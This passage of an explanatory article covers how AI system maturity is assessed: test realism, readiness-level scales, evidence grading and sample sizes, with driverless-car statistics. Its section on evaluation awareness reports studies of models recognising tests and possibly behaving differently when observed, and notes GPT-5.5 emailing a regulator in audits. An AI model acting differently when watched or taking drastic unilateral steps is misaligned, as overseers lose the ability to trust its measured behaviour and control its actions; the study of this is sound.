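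In the modified environments, average success across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. The models' ranking also changed. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 in the original environments (94.5% to 92.7%) but lost to it in the modified ones (61.9% to 74.7%). When the researchers used the instruction to disclose the change, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance. A test whose instructions describe every peculiarity of its environment may therefore overstate how well an agent copes at work, where nobody lists them in advance.

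The researchers kept only changes that defeated the original solution and left another one possible, so these losses don't estimate what ordinary software updates would do. To check whether the changes were credible, they had the model GPT-5.5 rate all 345 from 1 to 5 on whether the condition could arise in practice (occurrence plausibility) and how well the test reproduces it (realization fidelity).

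| Score | Occurrence plausibility | Number of changes | Realization fidelity | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Implausible, or specific to the test | 0 | Unfaithful or incoherent | 0 |
| 2 | Possible but contrived | 10 | Crude substitute | 1 |
| 3 | Plausible in some deployments | 86 | Simplified, but with the central effect | 43 |
| 4 | Recognisable real change | 222 | Faithful, with minor simplifications | 105 |
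| 5 | Documented or widely recognised failure | 27 | Direct or near-exact reproduction | 196 |
| Mean | | 3.77 | | 4.44 |

The counts are more informative than the means because the scales are ordinal. More than half of the changes got the top score for fidelity, but only 27 got it for plausibility. A single "realism" score would have obscured this difference. The retailer could ask the same two questions about a simulated fraud, namely whether customers really attempt it and whether the simulation carries it out as they would.

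The ratings are weak evidence. Each is a single judgment by GPT-5.5, which also designed and built the changes and may rate them as more plausible than an experienced system administrator would. The ratings also apply only to the changes, so a fault can be rated realistic even if the task containing it is artificial.

Another approach is to ask a judge to tell the synthetic environment from the real one. *WebWorld* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge, showing it a generated web page and a real one and asking which is more realistic. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a similar blind comparison to choose the judge, which is a sensible precaution because a poor judge will find almost any simulation convincing. A candidate that can pick out the real response must be detecting small differences, so it should also be better at scoring a simulation against the real environment's output.

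People can act as judges too. For *BEAGLE* (2026), which simulates students, 71 participants made 852 judgments about whether records of students at work were real or simulated. They correctly identified 62.2% of the real records but only 43.4% of the simulated ones, because they tended to call records real. Each person saw equal numbers of both, so overall accuracy was about 53%, little better than guessing. A retailer could give its refund staff the same test with real and simulated customers.

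Passing such a test shows only that a simulation looks right, so *WebWorld* separately scores whether each generated page reflects the true effect of the agent's action. *EnvSimBench* (2026) focuses on whether simulations respond correctly. It gives a language model the current state and the code behind an action, asks it to predict what happens next, and compares the prediction with what the working software does. The results cover only rules that someone has specified, so environments with implicit rules, such as the refund staff's leniency towards loyal customers, need separate validation.

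### When a system recognises the test

An unrealistic test can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it can distort results in both directions. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A refund agent that identified the retailer's copy as a simulation might check each request with unusual care, or it might pay out freely because the money isn't real.

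Some of the most detailed recent measurements of test realism come from alignment tests, which look for harmful or deceptive behaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates the environment of the model being tested. The paper cites earlier Petri audits in which some models said they suspected a test in 17–21% of cases. In another set of audits, models rated the audit transcript less realistic than a paired transcript from real use 95% of the time.

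The two figures differ so much because they measure different things. Counting spontaneous remarks gives a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking a model directly to compare transcripts probably gives something closer to an upper bound, because a model that can spot the artificial transcript when asked may never consider the question while working.

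Ahlqvist and colleagues used the direct comparison to test whether they could make audits more convincing. Before each step, the auditor drafted several possible actions, a copy of the tested model criticised them, and the auditor revised them. The copy then chose the version that looked most like real use. Afterwards, the researchers paired each audit with real conversations and recorded how often the tested model ranked the audit as more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit about half the time.

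| Tested model | Ordinary audit ranked more realistic | Refined audit ranked more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The refinement helped with every model, but all four could still usually tell they were being audited. In coding scenarios, the researchers also ran the models inside software that programmers use with them, such as Claude Code. This raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, while the other models tested stayed at 3% or below. Realistic tools were evidently not enough to make the whole situation convincing.

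More realistic audits also produced different findings. An overall score for concerning behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. The refined audits also differed in content, with fewer blunt requests and looser adherence to the original instructions, so the higher scores don't establish that the three models had been hiding bad behaviour from the cruder tests. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score came from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, which it took when the scenario offered clear evidence of wrongdoing and nobody else to contact. The refined audits did not create that situation. Ahlqvist and colleagues think that current models rarely appear to game the evaluations.

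These percentages show how often a model can pick out an alignment test, so they can't be used to correct a capability score. A model that recognises every test might still settle refunds exactly as well in a test as in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models, treats detecting a test and changing safety-relevant behaviour as separate questions. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. The same caution applies to claims about competence.

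A tester could measure the effect on competence with a design like Singh and colleagues'. The tester would keep the tasks and the grader the same and change only the details that suggest a test, such as customers named "Test User" or order numbers that run from 1 to 3,000. Any difference in success rates would estimate how much those details affect that agent's performance. It would miss the effect of any signs the tester hadn't noticed.

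For ordinary evaluations, the International Network simply asks evaluators to report any remarks in which the model identifies the situation as a test, and to discuss how this might affect the result. A model may recognise a test without saying so, and how to measure this unspoken awareness is still an open research question. The retailer could search its 3,000 simulated cases for such remarks and compare the agent's success with and without them. Even a large gap might not be caused by awareness, because a badly written request may be both easier to recognise as artificial and harder to resolve.

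## Assigning a level

Once the claim and the test environment have been described, an assessor can assign a level. The Unified AIRL has the most explicit published rules for doing so. Vasquez and colleagues wrote them for a human or language-model assessor with only a written account of the work. The assessor finds the level of the test environment, then lowers that level if the account reveals certain defects.

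### Finding the environment level

The starting point is the most realistic environment in which somebody has shown the system to work. For the refund agent, this is the pilot with live customers, which suggests level 7. The benchmark and the simulated copy belong at lower levels, but they don't lower the result because the rules base it on the most advanced evidence, not an average.

The meaning of "working" is less clear. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at seven organisations that use readiness levels and found no guidance on what to do when a technology passes some tests and fails others, or on whether a test should use normal or worst-case conditions. The retailer can at least apply the standard in the claim, which the pilot just met with 57 correct settlements out of 60.

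Assessors follow several further rules to avoid grading too generously. Plans don't count, so a supplier that intends to add monitoring next spring can't claim level 9 today. Where an account fits two neighbouring levels, the assessor chooses the lower one. For example, if a report leaves it unclear whether anyone outside the supplier's team saw the agent working inside the returns process, as level 6 requires, the result stays at level 5.

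A system does not inherit the maturity of a bought-in component. The language model inside the refund agent may have millions of users, but that is no evidence that the agent applies this retailer's policy correctly. Likewise, if the supplier replaces the payment tool in an agent already in service, the agent's level depends on the current state of the new tool.

A system with several essential parts takes the level of its least mature one, a rule that Vasquez and colleagues adopted from Lavin and colleagues. For example, the agent might depend on a fraud filter that was switched off during the pilot and that the supplier has tested only on a public dataset. The filter would be at level 3, so the agent would be too. A filter that the retailer could do without would not be essential and would not affect the agent's level.

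The assessor also has to grade the work against the full scope of what its description claims. If the evidence covers only part of the claim, the assessor assigns the level it supports for the whole claim, which is usually lower. The refund pilot can't support level 7 for a claim about settling all requests without staff approval, because it covered low-value requests and staff released the payments.

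Vasquez and colleagues give no formula for this reduction. A reasonable method is to find the most realistic test that covered the whole range of requests. If the simulated requests included expensive goods, that test is the one on the copy of the retailer's system. It would count as level 5 if the requests came from the retailer's own records and level 4 if the supplier made them up. Alternatively, the supplier could narrow its claim to low-value refunds for which staff release the payments. The pilot would then support level 7, provided the account reveals no defects.

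### Caps for known defects

A test can be realistic and still rest on poor data or an unclear legal position. Vasquez and colleagues therefore check six dimensions taken from *Assessing Technology Readiness for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning based Innovations* (2019), by Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer. The 2019 model gave each dimension its own scale of five to nine levels and rated an innovation by its lowest dimension. On the legality scale, level 1 meant it was completely unclear whether anyone could lawfully use the data, and level 8 required a supreme court ruling that explicitly allowed it.

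The Unified AIRL replaces these ladders with caps. A cap is an upper limit on a level because of a known defect, however realistic the test was. Each dimension has a cap of 9, 6 or 4, depending on how serious the defect is. A cap of 9 has no effect. The defects in the last column are invented examples.

| Dimension | What it covers | Possible defect in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The use case and the criteria for success | Nobody has decided whether a referral to staff counts as a failure |
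| Data existence | Whether the necessary data exist and the team can get them | The supplier has no access to records of long disputes |
| Data format and quality | Understanding of the format, measurement of quality, bias and imbalance between classes | Nobody has compared the pilot's requests with the usual mix |
| Data legality | Personal data, and freedom to operate without infringing patents | The supplier may lack permission to process customers' photographs |
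| Expert knowledge | Specialist knowledge recorded where the task needs it | Nobody has written down when staff make exceptions for loyal customers |
| Algorithm | Choice of method, evaluation on real data, tuning | The supplier has never tested the agent on real requests |

In the EU's version of the scale, level 4 is the highest for laboratory work and level 6 is the highest for a relevant environment. A cap of 4 therefore gives a system in live use the same level as one tested only in the laboratory.

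An assessor may impose a cap of 6 or 4 only if the account contains positive evidence of a defect, and must quote the passage. If the account doesn't mention a dimension, that dimension's cap is 9. In a regulated field, a system can't be graded above level 7 unless the account states that it has certification or approval.

The final level is the lowest of all these numbers:

> Level = min(*E*, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄, *c*₅, *c*₆, *R*)

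Here *E* is the environment level, *c*₁ to *c*₆ are the six caps in the order of the table, and *R* is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field and 9 for any other system. *E* already includes the rule about essential parts.

For the narrower claim about low-value refunds, *E* is 7. Suppose that, according to the pilot report, nobody compared the 60 requests with the retailer's usual mix of low-value requests, so most of the 60 could have been simple cancellations. This is a defect in data quality. If the assessor considers it the less serious kind, the level is min(7, 9, 9, 6, 9, 9, 9, 9) = 6.

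The choice between 6 and 4 is debatable. In their own test, Vasquez and colleagues capped a tomato detector at 4 because its real validation data had unbalanced classes. An assessor who followed that precedent might cap the refund pilot at 4 too. For the claim about all refunds, *E* is 4 or 5, so a cap of 6 would not change it.

### The test on ten theses

Vasquez and colleagues tried their rules on ten master's and doctoral theses in robotics and computer vision, all from one institution. The language model Qwen3-32B graded every thesis from its title, abstract and conclusions, along with a summary of the experiments written by another model, Gemini Pro.

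The researchers compared four arrangements. In three, the model assigned a level in a single step, using a different scale each time. In the fourth, called RAIL, separate copies of the model formed a panel: one judged the environment, and six others each looked for defects in one dimension without seeing the other verdicts. Ordinary code then took the lowest verdict, and a "chief expert", also a language model, could lower the result but not raise it.

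| Scale and method | Mean level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's original levels, single model | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| AI Watch's levels, single model | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified AIRL, single model | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Unified AIRL, panel | 4.5 | 3–5 |

The model put six of the ten theses at level 7 on AI Watch's scale. One of these reconstructed a single object using a real stereoscopic camera. The model gave it a 7 even though its output included the caveat that testing one object left the method's generality uncertain. Vasquez and colleagues consider such levels inflated because academic projects usually end with a proof of concept or a prototype. That is plausible, but no experts had graded the theses, so the correct levels are unknown.

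The means can also mislead because the levels are ordinal. NASA's original levels and the Unified AIRL both averaged 4.7 with a single model, but only three of the ten theses received the same level on both scales.

Changing the rules had a larger effect than adding the panel. Switching the single model from AI Watch's levels to the Unified AIRL lowered the mean level by 1.5. Replacing the single model with the panel lowered only two theses, by one level each, and took about six times as long (131 seconds per thesis instead of 22). One was the thesis on tomato detection, which the single model had given level 5 after finding no defects. But the panel member responsible for data quality quoted the sentence reporting the uneven classes.

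Another thesis shows how a sensible final level can hide a mistake. Its author put an image-segmentation model on a public cloud platform. The panel member judging the environment took this for a prototype in operation and proposed level 7, which a cap then lowered to 4. Vasquez and colleagues call the panel member's reading debatable, because a web endpoint (an address to which anyone can send data) is not a pilot with real users.

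However, the cap came from a separate defect that the thesis happened to disclose, so it did not correct the misreading. Without the cap, the 7 might have remained. The chief expert is supposed to catch such errors, but it did not lower any level in the classifications that the researchers audited.

The test therefore helps show how the rules operate, but it can't establish how accurate they are. It covered one institution, one type of document and one grading model, with a single random seed. The summaries add uncertainty too, because if Gemini Pro left out a sentence in which an author admitted a defect, the panel would have treated the defect as absent.

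### Agreement between human raters

Expert ratings would be a good yardstick for such a test only if experts tended to agree. Interviews by Olechowski and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. A manager at the machinery maker John Deere said that whoever favours a technology will "interpret the TRL higher than everybody else". At the aircraft manufacturer Bombardier, reviewers who had read the same definition disagreed about whether it called for a specific test or only a simulation. Sometimes the person who knows a technology best also has to rate it, and that person may want to protect its funding. These are anecdotes about hardware, so they don't show how often raters of AI systems would differ or by how much.

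In the health research study *Gerontechnology Acceptance in Thai Older Adult Care Facilities*, specialists independently rated care technologies on the nine-level scale. Their ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.71, which the study describes as acceptable agreement. But alpha measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together. A rater who always scored two levels above everyone else would not reduce it, so the figure doesn't show that the specialists chose the same levels. The study used the median rating after one round of feedback.

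A three-level scale may make agreement easier than a nine-level one, but it distinguishes fewer stages of development. *Artificial intelligence in eating disorder research* (Caliskan, Sari and Binokay, 2026) sorted 66 studies into three levels of readiness, using boundaries defined in advance.

In other assessments, the raters settle the level by discussion. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for Traditional Chinese Medicine classic formula development*, revised their ratings until no author had an unresolved objection. They state that they have no agreement statistic. They publish the evidence behind each rating so that others can check it, but a consensus level doesn't show how far apart the raters were at the start.

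*A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity* includes a pilot study that tries out ways of measuring whether different raters agree and whether the same rater gives the same answer twice. Because the pilot is a test of methods, it helps prepare for a larger study of reliability but can't replace one.

Comparisons between models and experts are just as small. Vasquez and colleagues cite an earlier language-model assistant that matched the experts' level for four out of eight prototypes and came within one level for another three. An error of one level could change the decision of a retailer that requires level 7 before it lets an agent issue refunds, though it may not matter in a survey of a whole field. The retailer could ask two people who don't work for the supplier to grade the evidence separately and write down their levels and reasons before comparing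 them.

### What the minimum rule gains and loses

Taking the minimum prevents strong results from making up for a serious defect. Suppose the refund agent has an environment level of 7 and its only defect is an unresolved legal question, which caps the level at 4. The average of the environment level and the six caps would be 8, higher than the pilot alone could justify. The minimum is 4, which is more sensible because a successful pilot is little use if the retailer may not lawfully process the data.

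A study can test an AI system in a realistic setting and still have serious weaknesses. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 1,263 studies using a medical version of the readiness levels. Level 5 required validation in a setting that the developers had not used to build the model. Of the studies from 2021 to 2024 that reached this level, only 17% had a low risk of bias, compared with 9% of studies at lower levels. Most level-5 studies had a high or unclear risk.

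Taking the minimum discards most of the information that went into it, and engineers have long complained about this. A manager at BP described a blowout preventer, a safety device for oil wells, that needed new valves. Nobody had tested the valves under the sea, so they were at level 3 and the whole device was rated 3, which alarmed senior managers. Yet a test in a pressure chamber could quickly have raised the valves to level 5. A director at the defence company Raytheon saw an advantage in the same rule because it helps managers quickly see where to direct resources.

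For the refund agent, a level of 4 could mean that a live pilot went well but a lawyer still has to check a contract, or that the agent has never handled a real request. The first problem might take a week to solve and the second several months. If two dimensions each cap the agent at level 4 and the supplier fixes only one, the agent also stays at level 4 despite the progress.

Some assessors avoid giving a single number. BP's management received a bar chart of more than 500 components, arranged by level and by how difficult they would be to develop. Huang and colleagues rate components separately, for a stated use, and give a range for each broad technology. Language models for traditional Chinese medicine, for example, span levels 1 to 5. Reporting only the lowest level would suggest that the whole field had barely begun. RAIL records the environment level, the caps and the quoted passages,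 so a purchaser could report "7, capped at 4 for data legality" instead of "4".

False alarms are another problem, because a single mistaken cap is enough to lower the level. If each of the six graders wrongly found a defect in 5% of sound projects, and their mistakes were independent, about 26% of sound projects would get at least one false cap. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual rate. The chief expert could object to a false cap but not remove it. Requiring a quotation for each cap should help, because readers can check whether the passage describes a defect.

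A missed defect has the opposite effect, and the rule about silence makes missed defects more likely. The tomato thesis lost a level because it disclosed that its classes were uneven. With the same data and no mention of the problem, it would have kept the 5. A supplier who knew the rules would therefore have a reason to disclose less. Vasquez and colleagues justify the rule by pointing out that the grader sees only a written account of the work. They use a panel partly because, in early trials, a single model tended to break the rule by inventing defects in dimensions that the text did not mention. Their software treats an unreadable answer from a panel member as a cap of 9, so a technical fault can't lower the level but can hide a defect.

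PROBAST-AI, a tool for judging the risk of bias in medical prediction models, handles missing information differently. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis of the use of natural language processing to triage outpatient referrals* explains that a study with high concern in any domain is rated high concern overall, much like a minimum rule. If no domain is of high concern but at least one is unclear, the overall rating is "unclear", so a study can't earn a good rating by omitting information.

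Such omissions are common. Berkhout and colleagues used an earlier version of the same tool to assess 1,103 studies that had developed a model. They could not judge the participants in 34% of the studies or the analysis in 40%. The analysis was unclear in 25% of the studies that cited a reporting standard, compared with 43% of the others. More careful researchers may be more likely to cite a standard, so this doesn't prove that the standards caused the difference.

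A retailer can ask its supplier for details missing from a pilot report. Until it gets an answer, it can mark the dimension as unknown and report a range of levels. For example, the report might not mention whether the supplier may lawfully use customers' photographs. The narrower refund claim would then be at level 6 if the use is lawful, and could be as low as level 4 if its lawfulness turns out to be unresolved.

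## Weighing realism against control and sample size

The Unified AIRL grades a study mainly by where it took place and caps the level of studies with certain known defects, but no cap applies to a small sample or a missing comparison group. A study can therefore earn a high level and still support a claim less well than a study at a lower level.

### How realistic data can mislead

In ordinary use, nobody plans which cases a system will get or what to compare it with. Suppose the refund agent goes into service in February and complaints about refunds fall by a third. The agent may have caused the fall, or the Christmas returns may have ended. To tell which, the retailer would need to compare the agent's requests with similar ones that its staff handled in the same weeks.

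Operators also tend to give a new system the easy cases. Suppose the agent correctly settles 98% of simple requests but only 70% of difficult ones, and a fifth of all requests are difficult. Its overall success rate would be 92.4%, but a pilot with only simple requests would put it at about 98%, and adding more simple requests wouldn't correct the error. Human corrections can also inflate a score. If six of the pilot's 57 successes came from staff corrections, the agent alone settled 51 of the 60 requests, or 85%.

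Other failures never enter the record. Customers will probably complain about a refund that is too small but may not report one that is too large. Many road accidents also go unreported. The driverless taxi company Waymo cites a federal estimate that police receive no report of 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries. Companies that run driverless cars, however, must report any contact that allegedly causes damage, so comparing their counts with police counts for human drivers would make driverless cars look worse than they are.

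Interpreting a count of failures also requires a comparable measure of how much the system was used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents with self-driving cars by the miles driven and gets 1.67 per million miles, not far from a national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. The paper advises caution because the incidents include near misses and software faults from several places, while the miles come only from California. The number of incidents rose slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, although neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

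An artificial test can still settle a question if the result is bad enough. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Even if the tests exaggerated the crash rate a hundredfold, the system would still crash about ten times as often as people do.

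### Should realism or control come first?

The Unified AIRL and similar scales put realism first. The argument for this is that people want to know how a system will perform in use. Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluation improved safety in other industries because it tracked real-world risks. Some failures appear only when people use a system. For example, AI-generated code may run correctly, but its users may misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. A benchmark that only runs the code would miss this.

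In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that a benchmark can measure how often a system answers accurately, but not whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work. They think evaluators can make broader claims as their tests include more of the context. Neither group wants live use to replace all other tests. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing in stages before release, as drug and aircraft makers do, and comparing several methods because each has flaws.

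Traditional hierarchies of medical evidence put control first. Their defenders argue that a realistic setting helps little if investigators can't tell what caused the result. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of claims that large general-purpose models can replace specialised ones, provides some support for this view. It rates 43 studies in six areas, including whether the competing systems had equal budgets and whether test material had leaked into the training data.

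Of the 258 ratings, 32% were low risk, 13% were high risk and 55% were unclear because the source did not give the necessary information. Only three studies had a low risk in at least four areas and a high risk in none. Each was either an independent re-analysis or an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what difference it makes. None presented a new system. However, most of the six areas concern control and none concerns the realism of the setting, so the instrument was likely to favour controlled studies. The ratings don't show that controlled studies better predict performance in use.

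Other writers reject general rankings. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) that an ideal randomised trial proves its conclusion only for the population it studied. Applying the result elsewhere takes knowledge the trial doesn't supply. Jacob Stegenga argued in *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014) that medicine should abandon evidence hierarchies, even the most sophisticated ones.

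Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, take a similar position on AI agents. They judge the quality of evidence separately for each claim. They list what each kind of source can best support and call their categories "not a single prestige ranking". A technical specification, for instance, is the best source on the messages that two programs exchange, but poor evidence that either program does its job. A controlled experiment can show that a robot can do a task without showing that it will be safe over months of use.

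One reply is that a ranking restrains the assessor. Without one, a supplier could pick whichever study makes its product look best and then explain why that kind of study matters most. Another reply is that a ranking can serve as a default, which assessors follow unless they can state a reason to depart from it. This answers the objection that a well-run study of a lower-ranked type may be better evidence than a careless study of a higher-ranked type, but assessors still have to choose the default.

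The objection is also much weaker once the retailer has written down a claim, because the retailer then has to rank evidence for that claim only. To find out whether the agent does better than staff, it should prefer a randomised comparison on live requests, which is both realistic and controlled. To estimate the share of all refunds that the agent gets right, it needs a random sample of live requests but no comparison group. If the supplier claims that the agent never pays the wrong person, one confirmed payment to the wrong person in a faithful copy of the system refutes the claim.

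### GRADE

GRADE, medicine's most prominent system for rating evidence, provides a procedure for setting a default rating and revising it. Assessors consider all the relevant studies together and rate their certainty about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. *Impact of clinical decision support systems (cdss) on clinical outcomes* (2025), a plan for a review of software that helps clinicians make decisions, follows the usual pattern, in which evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies starts lower. The reviewers then look for reasons to lower the rating.

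There are five such reasons. The refund details in the table are invented, and some are new.

| Reason to lower the rating | Pilot with live customers | Simulated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias: the design or scoring may distort the result | Staff may have corrected mistakes before the count | The supplier wrote both the simulation and the scoring program |
| Inconsistency: studies disagree without a good explanation | Cannot be judged from one pilot | Cannot be judged from one simulation |
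| Indirectness: the study differs from the case of interest | Only low-value requests, and staff released the payments | A program played the customers |
| Imprecision: the sample is too small | 60 requests | Little concern, with 3,000 requests |
| Reporting bias: unfavourable results may be missing | The supplier may have run other pilots | The supplier may have reported the best of several runs |

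Assessors can also raise a rating, mostly for studies without randomisation, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely distortions would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

Low environment fidelity is a form of indirectness, which is only one of GRADE's five reasons for rating evidence down. This is a strong argument against treating a scale based only on realism as a complete measure of evidence. GRADE can't replace such a scale without changes, though, because its starting levels favour randomised trials, which suit questions about whether a treatment makes a difference. The claim that an agent settles 95% of requests correctly involves no comparison, so a randomised trial is not the obvious way to test it. *The Illusion of Replacement* similarly argues that medical checklists for bias don't transfer to comparisons between AI systems, because they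 assume a study of a treatment's effect.

Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, adapted GRADE's five reasons to machine-learning research. They reviewed 2,289 studies of routing, in which software decides which part of a model, which model or which agent should handle an input. They rated eight main findings, one as moderate, three as low and four as very low.

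The claim that most routing systems choose among the available options instead of blending them, which describes the field, received the moderate rating. Claims that one approach works better than another were rated lower, partly because researchers had chosen their own baselines. Of the comparative studies, 38% had a high risk of bias. One comparative finding was also inconsistent. Across 20 families of methods, those that more often reported better quality tended to report computing savings less often (correlation −0.54), but among studies from named journals and conferences the correlation shrank to −0.13 and was not statistically significant.

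Mai and colleagues also apply indirectness to more than the realism of the test environment. They suggest that remedies for problems in one kind of routing might work in another, but they rate this conclusion two levels lower for indirectness because nobody had tested whether the remedies work there.

Their ratings show how much can depend on the starting level. Their method section says comparative claims start at low, but every finding in their ratings table starts at high. One comparative finding in the table has two serious concerns and is rated low, which fits a start at high. If it had started at low, the same concerns would have brought it down to very low. Anyone who adapts GRADE to competence claims should therefore fix the starting levels in advance and publish them.

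### How many cases a claim needs

Imprecision is the easiest of the five problems to calculate. If an agent fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Sixty refunds without a mistake would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%, the most the supplier's claim allows. Testing for rare but serious errors takes far more cases. To show that the agent pays the wrong person less than once in 1,000 requests, the retailer would need about 3,000 requests with no such payment, and to show less than once in 10,000, about 30,000.

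When some cases fail, a confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true rate. The figures below use the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions.

| Test | Correct | 95% confidence interval | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 460 of 500 | 89.3% to 94.1% | General customer-service tasks |
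| Simulated copy | 2,880 of 3,000 | 95.2% to 96.6% | Requests like those in the simulation |
| Pilot | 57 of 60 | 86% to 98% | Low-value requests with staff checking |

The pilot's result of exactly 95% is compatible with an agent that gets one refund in seven wrong, so it does not confirm the claim. Testing about 460 requests would reduce the margin of error to roughly two percentage points either way.

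The bottom of the simulation's interval is only just above the claimed standard of 95%. If the simulation overstates the agent's performance by a quarter of a percentage point, correcting for that would put the bottom of the interval below 95%. More simulated requests would narrow the interval but would not remove this error. The retailer could estimate the error by also running the pilot's 60 requests through the simulation, although so few cases would reveal only a large discrepancy.

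These calculations assume the cases are independent. Suppose the supplier generated its 3,000 requests from 30 templates, 100 from each. Requests from the same template will tend to succeed or fail together, so the full set provides less information than 3,000 independent requests would. A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per group and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 requests provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. The interval then widens to about 93% to 98%, and the simulation no longer shows that the agent meets the standard even on simulated requests.

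### Self-driving cars

Driving is a hard case for this arithmetic because the worst failures are very rare. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers or safer. Their figures all use 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

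| What the test drive has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

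The top row applies the 3/*n* rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover that distance in 12.5 years, but would need about 500 years for the 11 billion miles in the bottom row. Detecting an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles. Even these distances are too low, because the calculations treat the human rate as exactly known. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone, and recommended also using simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies.

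At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
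| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

As Waymo's mileage grew, common outcomes became measurable before rare ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the earlier peer-reviewed comparisons. After 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark. After 56.7 million, researchers could divide the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The 271.3 million miles are enough to measure serious-injury crashes in all the cities combined. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 57 such crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about three. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate is uncertain, but the 95% confidence interval for its expected number of crashes over that distance is about 0.6 to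 8.8, far below 57.

A driving record without failures should be reported with the mileage behind it, as Waymo's figures for single cities show. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three of its cities, and its page lists a 100% reduction for each. The expected numbers below are the published mileage multiplied by the rounded benchmark rate.

| City | Miles | Expected at the human rate | Chance of having none at that rate |
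|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | About 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | About 3.6 | About 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | About 1.9 | About 15% |

A record with no failures is good evidence of a lower rate only if a system that just met the standard would have been expected to fail at least about three times. The Los Angeles record meets this condition easily and Austin's narrowly, but Atlanta's does not. An earlier Waymo update also reported no failures in Atlanta, when the expected number was about 1.2. An average driver would have had a 30% chance of having none.

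Deaths alone are still hard to assess. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles would involve about three deaths, so even a record with none would barely be enough to show a lower death rate. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The company now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months and 11 billion takes more than 50 years.

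The mileage also has to be compared with human driving, and nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo or to human drivers. The company instead tries to make the two groups alike by using human crash data from the same counties, leaving out freeways, and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the figures for human drivers because police never hear of some injuries. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

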